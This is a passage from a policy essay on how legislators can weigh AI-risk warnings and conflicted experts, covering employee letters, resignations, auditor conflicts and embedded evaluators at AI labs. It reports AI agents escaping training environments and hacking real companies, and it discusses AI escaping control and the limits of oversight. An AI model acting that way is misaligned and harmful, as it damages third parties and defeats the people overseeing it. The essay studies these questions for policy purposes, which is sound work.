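An expert with a stake in the work would warn only 2 per cent of the time if it were safe and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning from this expert lowers the probability to

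(0.70 × 0.02) ÷ (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.014 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 0.13.

The interested expert fails to warn about most dangers but rarely gives a false alarm. This expert is 15 times as likely to warn when the work is unsafe as when it is safe, compared with 8 times for the disinterested expert. The bias that weakens the interested expert's assurances therefore also makes their warnings stronger evidence of danger.

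These figures apply to an expert whom the legislator chose in advance and then questioned. People who warn the public usually volunteer, often from a large group. If a company had 5,000 employees and each had a 2 per cent chance of warning the public about safe work, about 100 would do so. If the work were unsafe and the chance were 30 per cent, about 1,500 would. The legislator would therefore learn very little from a single warning. They would need to know what share of the staff agreed, or to have reasons from the speaker that other people could check.

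### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace AI development if that became necessary. They were most worried about AI systems taking over AI research and improving faster than people could understand or control.

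The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause."

Signing carried very little risk. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division all signed, so most employees had little reason to fear their managers' disapproval. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* includes 267 anonymous signatories. The financial risk was small too. Suppose an engineer owned $2 million of shares, the letter raised the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown would cut the share price by 30 per cent. The letter would cost the engineer $6,000 on average, but one signature out of 1,134 would account for only about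 $5 of that.

The letter also mixed damaging claims with convenient ones, as Harris's confession did. The signatories admitted that their companies' systems might escape human control, which was awkward for those companies. But they also wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might please investors. And they wrote that competition kept any company from slowing down alone, which excused their employers. Their admission about control is no reason to believe the other two claims.

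Some signatories risked more in the 70 public comments. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Others were much less alarmed. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that trying to pace development could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. A legislator should not assume that the 1,134 signatories agree on how great the danger is.

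The vague wording helped attract so many signatories because, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will destroy civilisation, but begin a joint statement by saying it could greatly improve people's commutes.

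The letter still influenced at least one legislator. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it a week later, citing "the serious warnings from the people building" AI systems (Gottheimer, 2026, in *STATEMENT*). He also cited incidents in which such systems had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those break-ins were better evidence than the signatures because the affected companies could confirm them.

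### Two researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts that drew more than 100 million views, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported.

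By his own account, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Mills gave no figure for the shares Coxon lost, but they were probably valuable. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, so his criticism of OpenAI could also have cost him money. But he became famous, and an experienced AI researcher can easily find another well-paid job.

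Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what it would do under pressure. His warning was a prediction, and giving up shares doesn't make anyone better at predicting. He could, however, report directly on what his colleagues said. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which published his posts in Turkish, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words carefully in the press but voiced their fears in private.

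One colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger still worked there, so he risked annoying his employer. He was also admitting a gap in his own field, although such an admission can help a research team ask for more staff.

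Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He also said Google had acted responsibly. Resigning probably cost him little beyond a few years' pay at the end of a long career.

Hinton's warning did put his reputation at stake. His work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, had made him one of the most admired scientists in the field, and he now said that part of him regretted that work. He also no longer believed, as he once had, that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. A scientist who admits that his life's work may be dangerous, and that he misjudged how soon it could be, has less to gain than one who repeats an old warning. But Hinton's expertise was in how neural networks learn, which helped him judge the technology's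 progress more than whether governments and companies could control it.

### Biologists who turned against mirror bacteria

In December 2024, more than 30 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to build. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

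Immune systems often recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and microbes that kill bacteria. They might therefore fail to detect a mirror bacterium, which could survive on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. If it escaped from a laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists wanted nobody to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

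In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala and John Glass describe why they changed their minds about making a mirror cell. They began working towards one in about 2018, hoping to study life without contamination and to make longer-lasting drugs, but abandoned the goal when they learned how deadly the result might be. Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, who also co-wrote the warning, had received $4 million from the National Science Foundation for research towards mirror cells, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*. By warning against the work, these scientists gave up the chance to be the first to make a mirror cell and made it harder to win similar grants.

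The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, estimated that a mirror cell might take up to 30 years to build, so nobody had to close a thriving laboratory. Adamala and Glass could continue their other work on synthetic cells. They also had a reason to protect the rest of their field from scandal, and wrote that synthetic biology's continued productivity depended on not damaging public trust.

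The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria also wanted regulators to leave the vast majority of synthetic biology alone, including research on small mirror molecules. They may be right, but this part of their advice was in their interest. Their warning doesn't make them more credible when they say their other research is safe.

Their case was nonetheless easier to check than Coxon's. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the reasoning, and its authors included immunologists and ecologists who had no mirror-cell research to give up. According to McCarty and Moorhouse, the report used words such as "may" and "possible" hundreds of times, and most of the leading scientists involved were sceptical at first. Nautilus reported that other scientists still disagree about how far to restrict the research. A legislator can see, without settling that dispute, that the authors had examined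 evidence from outside their own specialities and changed their plans.

### Warnings that benefit the speaker

An AI company that warns about its own products may not be acting against its interest, because the warnings could impress investors or lead to rules that burden rivals.

Suppose that a speaker who benefits from warnings would give one 60 per cent of the time if the work were safe and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning would then lower the legislator's confidence that the work is safe only from 70 to 61 per cent (0.42 ÷ 0.69). The objection therefore greatly weakens a warning as evidence of danger, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when their products were safe than when they were not.

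OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but they were still competing to develop more advanced models when Coxon resigned, according to Mint. Critics can reasonably ask why a company that believed its own warning would keep competing.

The companies' defence is that they face what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Suppose each company values the outcome at 4 if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Both will race, so each gets 2 when it could have had 3. A company in this position might sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down and keep building until the government did so.

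But a company that only wanted credit for asking would behave the same way, so endorsing the letter is almost no evidence of sincerity. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as Time reported, and they too kept building. Slowing down unilaterally would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI did pause some training after its agents' break-ins, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. That probably cost it money, but a company whose systems have just hacked other businesses has legal and practical reasons to stop and find out why.

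The advertising theory fits companies better than it fits Coxon. If the fears were a sales pitch, people would express them more strongly in public than in private, but Coxon reported the opposite. He was only one witness and named none of the executives, but he had given up his shares in the company he would have been advertising. The theory also doesn't explain why biologists would argue against an organism that nobody was selling.

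Whether a warning would burden rivals depends on what the speaker wants the government to do. Willison (2026) reported that in the same summer, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and competitors can use it to copy expensive systems cheaply. Anthropic argued for the crackdown by warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those dangers may be real, but the crackdown would also protect its business.

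"Pacing the Frontier" leaves the details open, so the letter doesn't show whether the resulting rules would hurt the leading companies or protect them. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said when he signed that he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A legislator could learn more about the companies' motives from the details they later lobby for.

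### What silence shows

A danger can be serious even if few insiders mention it, because they may have a lot to lose by speaking. The more they have to lose, the weaker their silence is as evidence that the work is safe, and the stronger a warning is as evidence that it isn't. Suppose experts would lose so much by speaking that only 0.1 per cent would warn if the work were safe, and 5 per cent if it were not. If the legislator is 70 per cent confident that the work is safe, one expert's silence raises that confidence only to 71 per cent, but one expert's warning lowers it to about 4 per cent.

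In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about the dangers of AI, shortly after OpenAI had released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns except to the companies that might be ignoring them. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

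Two years later, 1,134 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in a day, about three-quarters of them by name. More people may have been worried by then, because AI had become more capable and OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies. But the later letter was also milder, and senior executives had signed it, so the increase from 13 signatures to 1,134 is a poor measure of how much the danger, or employees' fear of it, had grown.

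Even when signing is easy, there can be many reasons an employee doesn't sign. An estimate that thezvi reproduced put the share of employees who had signed by that evening at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Some who didn't sign may have thought the danger was small, but others may have found the letter too weak, distrusted the government, or not known about it.

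### What a costly warning shows about character

Hardwig thought that outsiders have to trust experts' character because they can't check the experts' evidence. A warning that goes against an expert's own interest gives outsiders some evidence of that character. Someone who gives up shares or a research programme to give such a warning is probably honest about what they believe, and probably cares about the people who might be harmed. Outsiders would normally need to know an expert for years to learn as much.

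Warning against one's own interest is much weaker evidence of epistemic self-assessment, the ability to judge how reliable one's own knowledge is. People have given away their possessions because they sincerely but wrongly expected the world to end on a certain date. Coxon's resignation shows that he was worried enough to leave, but not that he could estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The mirror-life scientists provided better evidence by explaining what had changed their minds and how much they still didn't know. By McCarty and Moorhouse's account, they also thought that a small group of scientists shouldn't decide the rules, so they recognised a limit to their authority as well.

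The public also learns more from a resignation about the person who leaves than about those who stay, and departures can make the remaining staff less reliable witnesses. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers would tell the public about an alarming test result. If 5 of them resign in protest, only 5 of the remaining 95 would. The 5 who left can speak more freely, but they won't see the next result.

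Insiders who believe the work is safe cannot show their honesty as convincingly as those who warn of danger, because they sacrifice nothing by calling it safe. The nearest equivalent would be an opponent's assurance. A campaigner against virus research who conceded that a particular experiment was harmless might disappoint donors and allies, so that assurance would deserve more weight than a virologist's.

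## Using conflicted experts without simply deferring to them

Experts with a stake in hazardous work may lie to legislators, or they may sincerely believe something because it suits them. Institutions have several ways of taking advice from such experts, but most guard better against lying than against self-deception. This is a weakness because the experiments on auditors and forensic experts suggest that honest people often deceive themselves.

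### Disclosure to people who can check the work

Listeners in the coin-jar experiments allowed too little for an adviser's interest, even when it was disclosed. Reviewers who can examine the work itself may do better. RAND, an American research institute, relied on such reviewers when it published a paper whose authors had money at stake.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. The paper discloses that several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the priorities. RAND gave the full disclosure statement to reviewers with no financial interest in the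 recommendations, and asked them whether the methods could have favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported what they recommended.

RAND had good reason to ask. The industry leaders, officials and other experts who took part ranked specifications for top-tier security testing as the second most cost-effective priority, and protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important. Irregular sells both testing and auditing services. The rankings may still be right, since more than 20 people contributed to them, but a reader can't tell how much the design of the interviews affected the answers.

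Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers look harder at a paper when they know about its authors' conflicts. But in a large trial that Leslie John and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2019, a medical journal showed authors' disclosures to randomly chosen reviewers, and this made no significant difference to their ratings. RAND's reviewers also had specific questions to answer, which may work better than disclosure alone.

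A duty to disclose mainly discourages experts from hiding an interest. It does little when an expert declares a shareholding and sincerely believes that it hasn't affected their judgment. Asking someone else to check the work for bias can help in that case, because the reviewer doesn't need to know whether the expert was aware of the bias.

### Recusal and bans on shareholding

A stricter rule bars anyone with a stake in the decision from making it unless they give up the stake first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a version for outside auditors of AI companies. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company, while other team members could if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the company could answer a narrow technical question for the team but not lead it.

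A shareholder might do the actual audit while someone with no shares is lead auditor in name only. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that it exists under any conflict rule. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

A larger gap is that the rule covers only shares in the company under audit. A former OpenAI researcher who still owned OpenAI shares could lead an audit of Anthropic, provided they disclosed the holding. They would have a reason to find fault with Anthropic, but also a reason not to conclude that frontier AI in general is too dangerous to build. The rule therefore deals with an individual's conflict of interest better than with a stake the whole field shares.

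The European Union's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises its regulators to be independent of every provider of AI systems and to publish a declaration of their interests. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI relies more on disclosure and variety. Members must declare their conflicts, and no more than two may come from the same country or organisation. This limit stops one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't address interests that people from different companies share.

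Banning direct shareholding removes the largest temptation. Indirect holdings are harder to avoid but usually much smaller. If an auditor has $200,000 in an index fund with 3 per cent of its money in Anthropic, the auditor's stake in the company is worth $6,000, while Anthropic's staff hold equity worth millions of dollars each on average.

But experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that selling shares may not make someone neutral. A researcher who leaves an AI company and sells all their shares may still keep the friends and beliefs they acquired there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods during which people cannot move between a company and its auditors, which would give those attachments some time to fade.

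### Opponents and neighbours

A committee can include people with opposed interests, so that each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Models of biased experts suggest that a decision maker learns more from two experts with opposing biases than from two biased in the same direction. An opponent also helps catch both lies and sincere errors, because the opponent benefits from pointing out a bad assumption whether or not it was deliberate.

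American law has a weak form of this rule. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the government's advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints among their members. The act covers NSABB, the biosecurity board, but doesn't govern whom a committee hears from, which was the subject of Michael Osterholm's complaint in 2012.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatened humanity and asked them to find out why. By the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Legislators can't expect opposing sides to agree on a number, but the two sides can identify what they disagree about and which future events would show that one of them was wrong.

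Opponents can answer each other in writing without sitting on the same committee. Brundage and colleagues want audit records to include, where appropriate, the company's objections and the auditors' replies. A reader could then apply Anderson's test of whether each side answers the other. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A company would then gain less by withholding bad news.

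The main objection to panels of opponents is that they can make a fringe view look respectable. If 98 per cent of disinterested specialists agreed and the committee heard one person from each side, legislators might think the experts were evenly divided. Such panels are better suited to questions where there are few disinterested specialists.

Experts from neighbouring fields can also follow much of an argument, and their living doesn't depend on its conclusion. They include epidemiologists and biosafety specialists for transmissibility research, and statisticians and computer security experts for AI. Immunologists and ecologists did this for the report on mirror bacteria. Such experts are more useful against self-deception than against concealment, because they may question something that everyone in the field takes for granted, but they usually see only what insiders show them.

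Experts in neighbouring fields do hold different opinions, as the survey of scientists on nuclear risks showed, but they may also be less informed. A legislator can reduce that problem by asking them only about the part of the argument that falls within their own subject, such as how fast a disease would spread through a city.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues note that payment should not depend on the result, but that an auditor might still soften a report to win future work or keep access to the company. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence at risk once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. An auditor with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI.

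An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, provides some of the best evidence for paying auditors differently. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator and reported the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

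Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Those under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and their plants cut pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. The result also concerns honesty more than self-deception, because an auditor who writes down a false reading probably knows it. And the method relied on someone measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that an AI system will escape human control by taking a second measurement.

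### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them access similar to an employee's.

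Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, but said pooled or government funding would be better and that neither existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

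Accenture would easily pass a test based on the share of its revenue that comes from one client. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 1 per cent of it. A specialist non-profit with a budget of a few million dollars would fail the same test with a much smaller contract. But the Accenture staff who do the evaluations may care more about keeping Anthropic as a client than you would expect from its share of the firm's revenue.

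Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own none of its equity and should not depend on it financially. It also announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI systems. METR is less likely than most small evaluators to need a company's money, since it reported on its website in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still has to satisfy donors, and it depends on companies for access to their unreleased systems.

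On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its role looked much like contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

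The right to publish was harder to settle than payment. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The table shows the terms that four evaluators later received. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the announcements that Mowshowitz and Transluce published.

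| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access much like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on access | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
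| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the report but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR has the best terms, but much of the evidence can still be redacted under them. Its first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of protecting information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe broadly what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

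A legislator who reads the report therefore can't weigh most of the important evidence and has to rely on METR's interpretation. That is better than relying on Anthropic's, because METR has less to gain from a comforting answer. But the legislator is still epistemically dependent in the way Hardwig described, only on a different expert.

Transluce's terms exclude the systems that may matter most to the public. Companies often use their newest models internally before anyone outside can, and OpenAI's agents caused this summer's break-ins during internal testing. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, so legislators will learn something about the gaps, but not what Transluce found in them.

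Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Much of what insiders know isn't written down, so Apollo may often be unable to establish it independently.

Apollo is also allowed to talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." She also complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

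Even approved employees may be nervous about talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three people this autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that account, but employees will tell evaluators less if they believe it, whether or not it is true.

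Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, so readers have reason to check its claims. They can check this one against Transluce's own statements. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff, and that OpenAI decides whether it gets any access beyond the agreed terms.

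Evaluators also have a reason to go easy on developers because they want to keep their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, came close to confirming this after they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The admission does them credit, since it could only weaken confidence in their work, and it shows that an evaluator can feel pressure without taking any money.

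Embedding outside evaluators in a company is a better check on dishonesty than on self-deception. A company will find it harder to misdescribe its test results when six outsiders can see the originals. To catch sincere mistakes, evaluators must be free to ask questions the company hasn't thought of. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and on agreed terms of access. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures of success and publish them before seeing the results. That would stop both the company and the auditor from settling on a standard the system happens to meet.

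### Too few people without a stake

The most serious objection to all these arrangements is that a strict rule would leave hardly anyone competent to apply it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Their own proposal illustrates the difficulty, because its authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence if auditing becomes standard.

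The shortage already affects investigations. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last one. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". One measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would spread the available people even more thinly.

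Adding more evaluators would not solve every problem, because the science of evaluation is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators with no financial or other ties to the company face the same difficulty.

The usual reply to the objection is that people with a stake can supply facts without deciding what risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues' rule for lead auditors partly follows this principle, and it can allow more audits than a ban on all shareholders would. Suppose 200 people could competently work on an audit of a company, 150 of them own its shares, and each audit needs ten people. Barring all shareholders would leave 50 people, enough for five audits at a time. If only team leaders are barred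 from owning shares, all 200 people can work, enough for 20 audits at a time.

This works well for facts the leader can check. A shareholder can explain where a company stores its test records, and someone else can open them. Estimates are harder to check, and if a shareholder is the only person on the team who understands a safeguard, a leader who asks them how likely it is to fail will in practice be deferring to them. The leader can limit this by asking for the reasoning and the worst test results instead of a single number, and by getting an estimate from someone who owns no shares before the team compares answers.

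The same division of labour would suit virology, and the 2026 research policy partly adopts it by putting several professions on the federal review body.

The arrangement with the embedded evaluators is almost the opposite. Outsiders supply some of the facts, and the company, which has the largest stake, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to NPR, developers use evaluations in repeated testing and fixing before they decide whether to release a model. The voluntary White House accord that the leading companies signed in September commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't say how the reviews should work. Even if a perfectly independent evaluator honestly reported a danger, the company could therefore still release the model, unless a legislature gave the decision to someone else, such as a regulator with its own technical staff.
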